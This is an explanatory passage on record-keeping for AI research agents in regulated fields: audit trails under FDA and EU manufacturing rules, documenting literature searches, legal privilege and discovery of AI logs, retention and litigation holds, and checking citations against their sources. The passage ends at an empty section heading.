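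Suppose a researcher uses an agent to copy blood-pressure readings from hospital charts into a trial database. The chart shows 138, the agent enters 183, and a nurse later corrects it. The change history should preserve both values, when each was entered, and who entered it. FDA wrote the rule with human operators in mind, so the need for the agent to have its own identity is again an inference from the rule's purpose. The history would not show why the agent wrote 183, so the researcher also needs a link to the item in the chart that the agent read.

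The agent's prompts and working notes are usually outside Part 11, because no predicate rule requires them. But if a clinician dictates an observation to the agent and nobody records it elsewhere, the agent's text may be the first record of it and so belong in the case history. In 2018, FDA said it did not intend to assess hospitals' health-record systems for compliance with Part 11, even when trials draw data from them. Its assessment begins when the data enter the trial sponsor's system.

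### EU manufacturing rules and the limit on language models

The EU's guidance on good manufacturing practice (GMP) includes detailed guidelines on computer systems used to make medicines. They apply if a manufacturer uses an agent in production or quality control, for example to investigate why a batch failed a test. They do not cover a hospital's choice of treatment or a literature search about side effects.

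Under the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), which is still in force, a manufacturer should consider, based on a risk assessment, building into its systems a record of all changes and deletions relevant to good manufacturing practice. Staff should document the reason for each change and regularly review the record. Systems that manage data should record the identity of anyone who enters, changes, confirms or deletes data, with the date and time. If an outside company provides or maintains a system, a formal agreement must set out that company's responsibilities. The annex is guidance that interprets binding manufacturing law.

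A draft revision from July 2025 is stricter. The Commission consulted on it jointly with PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates. The draft calls for audit trails that automatically log "all manual user interactions", including who changed what, when and why. No user should be able to edit the trail, and someone not directly involved in the work should review it.

The word "manual" is hard to apply to agents, since an agent can change a value without any manual interaction. The draft's glossary defines an audit trail more broadly, by the events in a record's creation, modification or deletion, whoever causes them. A manufacturer would be unwise to rely on the narrower wording to leave an agent's changes out of the audit trail. The drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments on the revision by mid-2026 but had not finished reviewing them, according to GMP Publishing's *European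 GMP Regulations*.

PIC/S's separate draft annex on AI, *Annex 22*, covers models that do not change during use and that give identical outputs for identical inputs. It says that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. That exclusion applies to research agents built on language models. For other GMP work, a qualified person should always be responsible for ensuring that the output suits its intended use.

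Under this draft, an agent could not decide whether a contaminated batch is safe to release. It could probably collect papers on a cleaning method for staff training, if a specialist checked them. It is less clear whether the agent could summarize papers for a specialist who is deciding whether to release the batch. The specialist would make the decision, but a missing paper could directly affect it.

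The exclusion may still change. *Good manufacturing practice*, a European Medicines Agency (EMA) page on a workshop held on 30 June and 1 July 2026, reports that consultation responses suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI. EMA asked experts how reliably guardrails can prevent or catch invented data and wrong recommendations, and whether some critical decisions should remain off limits regardless of guardrails and oversight. The draft drew about 1,300 comments and was still not final in early November, although EMA had said in February that it expected a final text by the end of the year.

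The draft also calls for records of human review where a manufacturer has tested a model less because a person checks its output. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, by the consultant Sachin Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online, gives the example of a manufacturer that used AI to rate the risk of production problems and had quality staff approve each rating. A later comparison by site showed that the tool had never rated any problem at one packaging site as high risk, because its training data came from a different kind of site. The company could discover this only because it had months of results to compare. The draft of Annex 11 would support such checks by requiring audit-trail data that staff can search and sort, so locked PDF files would not be enough.

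### FDA's draft guidance on AI evidence for drugs

Annex 22 limits the kinds of model that a manufacturer may use, whereas FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a way to establish whether a model is credible for a particular task. The FDA document covers AI that produces information to support decisions on a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, such as AI used to identify and evaluate adverse reactions after a drug goes on sale. It excludes drug discovery, and it excludes internal uses such as drafting a regulatory submission if they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

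The guidance would therefore not cover an agent that improves the wording of a submission, but it probably would cover one that chooses which studies the company cites as evidence of safety, because those choices could affect FDA's decision.

FDA recommends seven steps. They might work as follows for a company whose agent screens new articles for adverse reactions to its drug:

1. Define the question: which of this week's articles describe a suspected reaction?
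2. Define the model's role: the agent reads every article, and a specialist reads only those it flags.
3. Assess the risk, which depends on the model's influence and the consequences of an error. Here it is high, because nobody reads the articles that the agent rejects.
4. Plan a test, for instance on 1,000 past articles in which specialists found 50 reportable cases.
5. Carry out the test. Suppose the agent flags 48 of the 50.
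6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate. A 96% detection rate may be too low if both missed cases were deaths.

The numbers and the task are invented, and FDA sets no general pass mark. If the result is inadequate, the company could have a specialist read a sample of rejected articles, or all of them.

The document is a non-binding draft, marked "Not for Implementation". FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still listed it as a draft in mid-2026, and no final version appears to have followed. RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* reports that FDA's drug centre added AI to its planned guidance topics in July. But *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes senior departures that make the agency's AI plans less certain. Searches for a newer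 version may need the term "super intelligence", which FDA (2026) now uses instead of "artificial intelligence" under a presidential order.

In January 2026, FDA and EMA issued ten joint principles for AI in drug development, including a risk-based approach across a product's life, according to *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026). The principles are considerations for companies and do not replace Part 11 or the rules on reporting adverse reactions.

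### Literature searches that someone else can check

A company that reviews studies of its own product has a reason to prefer favourable ones. The rules on literature searches counter this by making the company document how it searched, which studies it rejected and which it cites.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer assesses the evidence that its device is safe and performs as intended. Annex XIV calls for a systematic review of the scientific literature to find relevant data and gaps. The best-known guidance, MEDDEV 2.7/1 (revision 4, 2016), predates the regulation, but many manufacturers and assessors still use its methods. Manufacturers should check whether newer guidance has replaced the parts they use.

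MEDDEV recommends first writing a search protocol that sets out the question, databases, search terms and criteria for including or excluding studies. The manufacturer should then document the search well enough for someone else to judge the method, verify the results and repeat it if necessary. The manufacturer must look for unfavourable as well as favourable data. An abstract may be enough to decide whether a study is relevant, but the manufacturer should obtain the full paper before appraising it.

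In the 2017 revision of Module VI of its guidelines on drug-safety monitoring, or pharmacovigilance, EMA expects companies to search widely used medical literature databases at least once a week. It considers it good practice to record how the company constructed the search, which database it used and when it ran the search. It also suggests keeping the results, particularly when the search finds nothing. Without that record, an inspector can't distinguish a week with no relevant articles from a week in which the search failed.

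In the US, section 314.80 requires drug companies to review reports of adverse reactions from any source, including the scientific literature, but it does not specify which databases or search terms to use. It also requires them to keep records of the adverse reactions they know about, including raw data and correspondence, for ten years. EMA meeting notes list guidance on AI in pharmacovigilance among the agency's ongoing projects, so specific European rules for AI in this work may follow.

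### What an agent has to save

A research agent usually produces a report with a list of cited papers, but that list shows only the last stage of a documented search. Suppose a manufacturer's agent searches two databases for studies of a glucose monitor and gets 640 and 410 results. Removing 250 duplicates leaves 800 papers. The agent rejects 740 based on their titles and abstracts, reads the other 60 in full and cites 22. An assessor who sees only the 22 can't tell whether the 38 papers rejected after a full reading had weak methods or unfavorable findings about the monitor.

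The following items would let an assessor examine the whole search.

| Item to save | What it allows an assessor to check |
|---|---|
| Question and selection criteria, with the time of each version | Whether anyone changed the criteria after seeing the results |
| Name of each database, and date and time of each search | What the agent could have found that day |
| Every query exactly as sent, including limits on date or language | Whether the terms were too narrow; the same query can be run again |
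| Full list of results for each query | Whether the search found papers that the report omits |
| Decision on each paper, with a reason | Whether the agent applied the criteria consistently |
| Text that the agent read for each paper | Whether it judged the full paper or only the abstract |
| Model version, settings and instructions | Whether a change in the system explains a change in the selection |
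| Changes made by a person | Who is responsible for the final selection |

An assessor can check the agent's stated reasons for rejecting papers against the papers themselves, even though those reasons may not explain its choices. If the agent rejected a study as "not in humans" but the study had 300 patients, the rejection was wrong, however the agent reached it.

Repeating a search is harder than assessing one. A second person can run the same query in a medical database, with the same date limits, and expect similar results. They can't expect this from a general web search, because its rankings change and it may not list all the results. The agent may also send different queries the second time.

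A manufacturer can avoid much of this problem by separating the design of the search from its execution. The agent proposes search terms, and a librarian or safety specialist tests whether they find a set of papers already known to be relevant. Once that person approves the terms, ordinary software runs the same queries each week and exports all the results. The agent can then help screen them. Its screening may still vary, but the exported list shows which papers it chose from. This design is an inference from what the guidelines expect of any search, and none of them prescribes it for agents.

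### The hospital and the manufacturer

In the manufacturer variant, the drug's maker uses the same agent for its weekly safety search. The table compares the maker's position with a US hospital's when the hospital uses the agent to suggest a treatment.

| Record | Hospital | Drug manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Access log | HIPAA requires one; risk analysis determines its contents and, for routine entries, how long to keep them | HIPAA usually does not bind the company directly |
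| Change history | Part 11 does not apply unless an FDA rule requires the record, as in a drug trial | Part 11 applies to electronic records of adverse reactions that FDA requires; Annex 11 applies to EU manufacturing data |
| Search record | No general duty to keep one | EU guidance expects a record of each search; US law requires records of the reactions found |

If the hospital's patient suffers kidney damage, HIPAA lets the hospital report it to the drug's manufacturer without the patient's authorisation, because the manufacturer is responsible to FDA for the drug's safety. But the hospital must be able to include the report in a list of disclosures if the patient asks for one within six years. An agent that sends such reports automatically must therefore leave a record that the hospital can find by patient. An entry that reads only "used an external tool" would not be enough.

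The report becomes a required record once it reaches the manufacturer. If the agent changes the suspected cause from the company's drug to another medicine, the change history should preserve the original entry. If the agent's weekly search has already missed two published cases of the same kidney damage, the search record can show whether the query failed to find them or the agent rejected them. The company would have to correct the query if it failed to find the cases, or recheck the agent's other rejections if the agent had rejected them.

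The hospital has no equivalent duty to document the agent's literature search, but it has good reason to, because a physician needs the evidence behind the recommendation to review it. The physician's ability to do that also affects whether FDA treats the software as a device. The hospital could keep the queries and results with the run's ID, without the patient's name, and could then show them to an outside expert without opening the patient's chart.

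## Legal files: confidentiality, privilege and disclosure of AI logs

Keeping a full log of an agent's run can harm a law firm's client. Suppose a food company wants to end a supply contract early and tells its lawyer, in confidence, that it missed the deadline for giving notice. The lawyer has an agent research whether the company can still get out. The log contains the client's admission, the searches it prompted and the arguments the lawyer considered and dropped. If the supplier sues, it would want to read the log. But if the firm deletes the log once a lawsuit is likely, it may destroy evidence it had a duty to keep.

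Most disputes over AI logs so far have arisen in US discovery, the stage before trial in which each side must hand over relevant documents on request, even those that hurt its own case. Lawyers can resist disclosure on grounds of privilege or work product. Their duty of confidentiality covers more information but gives less protection against court-ordered disclosure.

### Three kinds of protection

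Confidentiality is a professional duty under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.6. A lawyer may not reveal information relating to a client's case unless the client gives informed consent, the lawyer has implied authority or a specific exception applies. The lawyer must also make reasonable efforts to prevent leaks. The duty covers nearly everything the lawyer learns about the matter, even from public sources, and the association's Formal Opinion 512 applies it to generative AI. It does not override a court order, because the rule lets a lawyer reveal information to comply with one.

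Attorney-client privilege is a rule of evidence that can defeat a demand for documents. Under the test Rakoff (2026) applied in *United States v. Heppner*, a communication is privileged if it is between a client and a lawyer, remains confidential, and is made to obtain or provide legal advice. Privilege covers what the client and lawyer told each other but not the underlying facts. The food company could refuse to hand over its email to the lawyer about the deadline, but a witness would still have to answer truthfully about when the company gave notice. Sharing a privileged communication with an outsider usually waives the privilege.

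Work-product protection under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(3) covers documents that a party or its representative prepares "in anticipation of litigation or for trial", whether or not they communicate anything to a lawyer. The other side can still get factual material if it has a substantial need and cannot obtain the equivalent without undue hardship, but courts protect a lawyer's opinions and theories much more strongly. Work-product protection is also harder to lose than privilege, because a party usually waives it only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way that makes an adversary much more likely to get it.

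The table applies these rules to the food company's case, assuming that the lawyer uses an agent whose vendor has promised to keep the data confidential.

| Item | Confidentiality | Privilege | Work product, once someone expects a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's prompt | Covered | Likely for the parts that reveal what the client told the lawyer | Strong, because it shows the lawyer's thinking |
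| Search history | Covered | Weak, unless a query reveals what the client said | Likely, because the searches can reveal strategy |
| Agent's notes | Covered | Only where they repeat privileged material | Likely, but perhaps weaker where they reflect no lawyer's thinking |
| Final memo | Covered | Strong if it advises the client | Strong, except for text that the lawyer puts in a public filing |

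These results are inferences from general doctrine, since no appeal court appears to have ruled on a law firm's agent logs. The search history and notes are the most doubtful items. A federal appeal court held in 1985 that a lawyer's selection of a few documents from thousands was work product because it revealed the lawyer's thinking. An opponent could argue that the agent chose most of the searches, but 40 queries about late termination notices would reveal the client's problem almost as clearly as the prompt.

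Work-product protection does not apply if the lawyer is only advising on a contract and nobody expects a lawsuit. The search history then has little protection in discovery except where privilege covers it.

### A client who used a public chatbot

The best-known ruling against protection is *Heppner*. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Anthropic's Claude in 2025 to write reports on possible defence strategies. He already knew he was the target of a criminal investigation. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers argued that he had entered information they had given him, had meant to use the results when talking to them, and had later shared the results with them, but they conceded that they had not told him to use Claude.

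In February 2026, Judge Rakoff, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, held that neither privilege nor work product protected the documents Heppner had created with Claude. Privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer and the exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy at the time said that the company trained on users' data and might disclose it to third parties, including regulators. Whether Heppner was seeking legal advice was a closer question, but he had acted on his own initiative and Claude disclaims giving such advice. Sending the results to his lawyers later could not make them privileged. The work-product claim failed because his lawyers had neither prepared nor requested the documents, and the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy when Heppner created them.

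In a footnote that may matter more to law firms than the main holding, Rakoff reasoned that even if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he would have waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. On that view, if the food company's manager pastes the firm's memo into a public chatbot and asks about the chances of winning, the company may lose its privilege over the advice. The law firm can prevent this only by warning the client beforehand, however carefully it protects its own logs.

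The ruling does not bind other judges, and it concerns a publicly available tool that a client used without a lawyer's direction. Rakoff suggested that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might have functioned like a professional acting as a lawyer's agent, within the privilege. Courts have long extended privilege to some accountants who help lawyers understand a client's affairs. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out that the decision also left open how privilege applies when lawyers use AI themselves, when the tool is not public, or when the provider has a different privacy policy.

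Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and warn that it threatens access to legal services through AI. They ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would keep the privilege. An article from the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association defends the decision, arguing that generative AI functions as an interlocutor rather than a passive tool. Rakoff's finding that a chatbot is not a lawyer is hard to fault. His reasoning on confidentiality is easier to attack, because many email services also store their users' messages and may disclose them to authorities, yet lawyers and clients routinely email each other without losing privilege.

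### Litigants without lawyers

Several courts have protected AI conversations, mostly for people representing themselves. On the day that Rakoff announced the *Heppner* ruling from the bench, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan denied a company's request for material on a self-represented plaintiff's use of AI in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. According to Paul, Weiss, Patti reasoned that AI programs "are tools, not persons", and that if uploading information waived work-product protection, that protection would disappear in nearly every modern drafting environment.

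Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, reached a similar result in Colorado. Archie Morgan, who had no lawyer, was suing a former employer for discrimination, and the company wanted to know which AI tool he was using. The judge held that Rule 26(b)(3) can protect Morgan's AI-assisted preparation because the rule's text covers material prepared by a party as well as by a lawyer. Using a commercial AI service did not waive the protection, since Morgan's opponent was unlikely to get the conversations without a court order. But Morgan had to name the tool because he appeared to have put the company's confidential information into it and had not shown how its name would reveal his strategy.

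In June, a New York state trial court followed *Morgan* in *Assini v Hayward* (Fischer, 2026). The plaintiffs had subpoenaed OpenAI for a self-represented defendant's prompts, uploads and outputs, including any he used to draft court papers or that mentioned the claims. The court quashed the subpoena but warned the defendant that his use of AI was frustrating the case. A day earlier, according to Jones Walker, the Texas Business Court held in *Tate Group v. Legacy* that a litigant's ChatGPT conversations were work product and that using ChatGPT did not waive the protection.

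These rulings conflict with *Heppner* less than they appear to. *Warner*, *Morgan* and *Assini* are about work product. A person without a lawyer has no lawyer-client communications to keep privileged. Dominguez Braswell also distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case in which the defendant had acted apart from his lawyer, whereas a self-represented litigant is both party and advocate.

The hardest case is a client in a civil lawsuit who has a lawyer but consults a chatbot alone. The text of Rule 26(b)(3) favours the client, but Judge Rakoff expressly rejected *Shih v. Petal Card*, an earlier civil ruling from the same court that had protected material a party prepared without a lawyer's direction. Until an appeal court decides the question, a client should assume that the other side may read the conversation.

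### A lawyer who uses a contracted service

A lawyer who uses a research agent under a vendor contract has a stronger claim than Heppner did, because the lawyer is doing the client's legal work and the contract can bar the vendor from training on the data or voluntarily disclosing it.

The closest ruling is *Tremblay v. OpenAI* from 2024. Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) recounts that authors suing OpenAI attached an exhibit of prompts and ChatGPT's summaries of their books. OpenAI asked for every prompt and output from their testing, including results that did not support their claims, but the court protected the testing as work product. The exhibit was already public, so a lawyer who submits AI output to a court can't expect to keep that output secret, and may have to argue about how much of the rest to disclose.

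Courts are also starting to specify the contract terms they expect for AI tools that handle an opponent's documents. They do this in protective orders, which limit how parties may use confidential material from discovery. Kirkland & Ellis' *A Federal Court Charts a Path on AI* (2026) describes the order in *Morgan v. V2X* as one of the first with detailed terms for language models. Justin Smith's *Morgan v. V2X, Inc. Decision Sets Precedent on AI Disclosure in Discovery* (2026) reports that the contract must bar the AI provider from training on the confidential data and give the user the right to have it deleted. The judge told Morgan that this ruled out standard versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

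Smith's *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (2026) covers another case, in which the court barred open AI tools for all discovery material but allowed secure, closed ones. Law firms in other cases can use the terms of both orders as a checklist when they buy an agent.

A contract with the agent's vendor may not bind the search services that the agent uses. If the agent sends a public search engine a query naming the food company and its missed deadline, that information leaves the environment the contract protects. The firm can limit the agent to legal databases it has under contract, or have software check each query for client details before the agent sends it.

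### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI in federal court in Manhattan for training its models on their articles without permission. They also allege that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces their text, and users' conversations could show how often. OpenAI was deleting some of those conversations, either as part of its ordinary practices or because users asked it to.

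On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve "all output log data that would have otherwise been deleted", as quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Must Turn Over ChatGPT Logs in New York Times Case*. OpenAI therefore had to keep copies of chats that users deleted. Law360 reported that District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place that June, despite OpenAI's objection that it harmed users' privacy. The duty to save new conversations appears to have ended in September 2025, though OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved.

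Wang then ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein affirmed the order in January 2026. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, the judges rejected OpenAI's proposal to search for conversations involving the publishers and hand over only those. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, which predate its filter against copied text, but postponed a decision on penalties.

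The same judge refused OpenAI's request for the Times's own AI logs. The Times would have had to review more than 80,000 entries for privilege (Susskind, 2026, *Discoverability of AI Data*), which the court estimated would take over 1,300 hours and cost more than $1 million. The court found that the logs were not relevant to the central issue, and that producing them would have been disproportionate even if they were. OpenAI's logs, by contrast, were evidence of what its product did.

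The production orders rest on relevance, proportionality and privacy protections. They do not let just anyone demand a law firm's AI records, and they do not decide whether a lawyer's conversations are privileged. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that the 20 million conversations came from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded customers of OpenAI's business, enterprise and education versions and its API. Those exclusions do not cover a lawyer who used a consumer account in those years. Even with the names removed, a detailed description of a dispute could identify the client.

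The preservation order also shows that a court order in a lawsuit unrelated to the customer may override a vendor's promise to delete data. If a service never stores the prompts, there is less data for such an order to cover, but the law firm then has to make its own record.

### When an expert witness uses AI

Material that would be protected if a lawyer held it may have to be disclosed to the other side if an expert witness relies on it. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*, a pollution case in Connecticut, the environmental group's expert, the historian Naomi Oreskes, used GPT-4o to filter documents that might be relevant to her report. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the group to disclose the prompts she and her team had used. District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order in November.

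Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) explains that Oliver added a separate reason: federal rules require an expert's report to disclose the basis for its opinions, and prompts that determine which documents the expert reads are part of that basis. An earlier agreement between the parties on expert materials did not help the group. Arnold & Porter (2026) concludes that an agreement may not protect prompts unless it expressly mentions them.

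The group has until 18 December 2026 to comply, but it may have little to hand over. E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* reports that the group told Shell in 2025 that nobody had stored the experimental prompts, and later argued that the order would compel it to disclose material that does not exist. A complete log would have let the expert show exactly how the filter worked. Without one, the other side can suggest that the filter removed unhelpful documents, and the expert cannot easily disprove it.

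In the food company's case, the lawyer should therefore use separate agent runs for private legal research and for choosing documents for an expert on the company's losses. If one run does both, the firm may have to separate protected entries from those it must disclose, and argue over each one.

### When deletion has to stop

A US party's duty to preserve evidence begins when it reasonably expects a lawsuit, which may be months before anyone files one. A letter threatening to sue or the party's own decision to sue will usually trigger the duty, but an ordinary business disagreement usually won't. Once the duty begins, the party must suspend routine deletion of relevant material, normally through a written instruction called a litigation hold. Susskind advises lawyers to mention AI chat histories in the hold and to find out which staff use AI and which tools they use, including note-takers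 that run in the background.

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies when electronic information is lost because a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and nothing can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence before telling jurors to assume that the lost information was unfavourable, or deciding the case against the party. A firm that forgets to switch off a vendor's 30-day deletion is therefore less likely to face these two sanctions than one that wipes a log after reading a damaging entry. State courts may apply different rules.

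A firm must preserve a relevant AI log even if the log is privileged, but it can withhold the log from disclosure and describe it in a privilege log, as Heppner's lawyers did with the Claude documents.

Work-product claims can also establish when the duty to preserve began. If the law firm claims protection for a prompt written on 1 March because it expected a lawsuit by then, it will struggle to argue that it was free to delete related material in April.

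The client's AI logs are often more important evidence than the firm's. If the food company's managers used an agent in February to decide whether ending the contract would save money, those records could show why the company acted. A lawyer's later involvement does not make them privileged. The firm's legal research is less likely to be relevant unless the lawyer's conduct becomes an issue, as in a malpractice claim or a hearing on false citations.

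### What belongs in the client's file

No general US rule requires a lawyer to keep every document from a case forever or sets a retention period for an AI agent's log. Model Rule 1.15 sets a five-year retention period after the representation ends, but only for records of client money and other property, and states have adopted different periods. State rules and ethics opinions on the rest of the file also vary.

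Model Rule 1.16(d) requires a lawyer, when the work ends, to give clients the papers to which they are entitled. Many states presume that clients may have the whole file, with limited exceptions such as internal notes about staffing. Others give clients only finished documents and what they need to protect their interests. The final memo belongs in the file under either approach. Where clients can have the whole file, the lawyer's prompts and the agent's notes may belong there too, because they resemble a junior lawyer's research notes. No authority appears to have settled this for agents.

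A firm that runs several clients' work through one agent account should separate the logs by matter from the start. Otherwise, when it gives one client its file, it could breach another client's confidentiality.

### Proposed Rule 707 on AI evidence

Logs could also help decide whether a court admits an AI system's output as evidence. US judges are considering a new Federal Rule of Evidence 707 for output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, but that a party offers without an expert witness. The current draft is in Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). The party offering the output would have to show that it:

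- will help the judge or jury
- rests on sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable methods
- applies those methods reliably to the case.

The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, and would have to give the other side reasonable notice.

A draft note to the rule would have courts consider "what records the system keeps, what is deleted", and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A second run may differ from the first, so a party would probably have to rely on an audit, which would be difficult without a log of the original run.

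The rule would not apply to the law firm's memo, because a memo on a point of law is argument, not evidence. It could apply if the firm offered the agent's own calculation that the supplier's late deliveries had cost the food company $2 million. If an expert witness relied on that calculation instead, existing Rule 702 would require the expert's methods to be reliable.

Rule 707 is not law and may never become law. The public comment period ended in February 2026. Critics said the original term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some saw no problem yet that needed a rule, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others said courts already face such a problem. In May, the advisory committee revised the draft but decided not to send it forward, and Proskauer reports that the advisory committee's parent committee agreed in June.

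Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes plans for an October symposium on whether proposed FRE 707 is necessary. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

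### How long the law firm should keep its logs

Keeping logs for a short time leaves less material for thieves or opposing parties to read. It also saves money, because someone may have to review every stored entry for privilege, and the Times's estimate shows how quickly that cost grows. Some clients and protective orders require deletion, and data-protection law may limit how long a firm can keep personal data.

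But the log may be the firm's best defence. If the client later claims that the lawyer ignored an important case, the log can show whether the agent found it and what the lawyer did next. Clients may bring claims years after the work, when the vendor has probably deleted its copy.

The risk that an opponent will read a stored log is limited, because privilege and work product cover much of a lawyer's material. A firm that deletes the whole log certainly loses its own evidence. But page texts and intermediate notes make up most of the log, and the firm is least likely to need them once a lawyer has checked the memo. A sensible policy would therefore keep different parts of the log for different periods, and apply the same schedule to every matter so that no deletion looks like a reaction to a particular dispute.

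Suppose the firm delivers its memo to the food company on 1 March. It keeps the memo, the lawyer's prompts and the passages supporting each citation for as long as it keeps the client's file. It also keeps the list of search queries for that long, in case the client asks what information left the firm, but restricts access to it. It deletes the remaining page texts and notes after 90 days, on 30 May.

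On 10 June, the supplier threatens to sue. The firm suspends deletion for the matter, exports any relevant runs that the vendor still holds, and tells the client to preserve its own AI conversations and stop discussing the case with public chatbots. If nobody had reason to expect a lawsuit before 10 June, the deletion on 30 May was probably lawful. If the memo of 1 March warned that the supplier would almost certainly sue, the duty to preserve had probably begun by then, and the firm should have suspended deletion that day.

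Once the lawsuit starts, the agent may also read the supplier's confidential documents. A protective order will often require the firm to return or destroy them when the case ends, including copies in the agent's logs. The firm should store those copies separately from its own prompts and notes, so that it can delete them without destroying the client's file.

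## Tracing each claim to its source

Even if an agent's log is complete, someone still has to compare each claim with its source. For court filings, the law makes the person who signs responsible for that check.

### Four tests for a citation

A cited claim can go wrong in four ways, and each needs its own test:

1. The source exists.
2. It says what the report claims it says.
3. It is current, and authoritative enough for the purpose.
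4. The report has not left out sources that point the other way.

Suppose the agent tells the food company that it can still end its supply contract, because notice that arrives a week late is valid if the delay harmed nobody. The memo cites *Harlow v. Dent*, a fictional decision that, in this example, appears in the official law reports. The citation passes the first test but could fail any of the others. The table shows how, with parallels from the finance and hospital cases.

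| What the citation fails | Food company's legal memo | Memo on a listed company | Treatment suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying what the report claims | *Harlow* excused a late payment, not late notice | The annual report shows a 12% fall in short-term debt, not in all debt | The trial excluded patients with weak kidneys, and this patient has them |
| Being current and authoritative | *Harlow* did excuse late notice, but a higher court overruled it | The company later corrected the figure | The journal has retracted the trial |
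| Standing alongside the contrary sources | *Harlow* is good law, but the same court enforces deadlines that a contract calls strict, as this one does | A rating agency cut the company's credit rating last month | A larger trial found that the drug causes harm |

Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains how to catch common legal errors. A lookup tool on CourtListener, a free database of US court records, catches cases that don't exist. The automated version compares citations with more than 18 million in the database. Catching a misstated case requires careful reading. A citator, which tracks how later courts have treated a decision, catches cases that a court has since overturned.

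Even checking whether a cited case exists can mislead. When a court punishes a lawyer for citing an invented case, it usually names the case in its ruling, so a search for the name returns a real judicial document. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a notice that the legal database Lexis is adding to such rulings, warning that they refer to "unverifiable citations that may be invalid". An agent that reads only a search result could miss the notice and treat the ruling as confirmation that the case exists.

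The fourth test requires knowing what else the agent found, which isn't in the citation. A reviewer needs the list of search results and rejected pages, or has to search again independently.

### Duties outside the courtroom

No general rule in finance, healthcare or legal work requires a citation for every claim. The most explicit duty to name sources applies to investment recommendations in the EU. Article 3 of Delegated Regulation 2016/958 requires anyone who produces a recommendation to separate facts from opinions and to identify the material sources clearly and specifically. The producer must also use reliable sources or disclose any doubt about their reliability.

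The US rules are looser. FINRA Rules 2241 and 2242, on equity and debt research, require a broker-dealer to have procedures reasonably designed to ensure that the purported facts in its research reports are based on reliable information. Rule 2210 forbids omitting a material fact if the omission would make a communication to the public misleading, which is a limited version of the fourth test. If the broker-dealer's memo leaves out last month's rating cut, it could break the rule even if all 25 of its citations are accurate.

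### What a lawyer certifies by signing

Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11, a lawyer or self-represented party who signs, files or later argues from a court paper certifies its legal and factual claims to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Legal arguments must have a basis in existing law or in a nonfrivolous argument for changing it (Rule 11(b)(2)). Factual claims must have evidentiary support or, if the filing specifically says so, be likely to have it after further investigation (Rule 11(b)(3)).

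The certificate covers the first two tests fairly directly, because an invented or misdescribed case is not existing law. It also covers an overruled case that the lawyer presents as good law. It does not guarantee that every citation is correct, since a lawyer who made a reasonable inquiry can still be wrong. But reading a cited case takes minutes, so a lawyer who didn't read it will struggle to argue that the inquiry was reasonable.

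A party that wants sanctions must normally give its opponent 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. A judge can start the process without that delay by ordering the lawyer to explain why the court should not impose sanctions. Any sanction must be no harsher than needed to deter a repeat.

In states that have adopted Model Rule 3.3, which sets out the duty of candour, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of law to a court and must correct a material one made earlier. The lawyer must also disclose directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction if the opponent has not.

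That last duty is the closest US lawyers have to the fourth test, but it applies only to authority the lawyer knows about. Suppose the agent opened the decision on strict deadlines but left it out of the memo, and the lawyer never read the log. The lawyer probably lacked the actual knowledge that Rule 3.3 requires, although a court can infer knowledge from the circumstances. If the lawyer did read the log, the entry for that decision would be good evidence of knowledge. This might tempt lawyers not to read the log, but they would still have duties of competence and reasonable inquiry.

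### *Mata* and *Ayinde*

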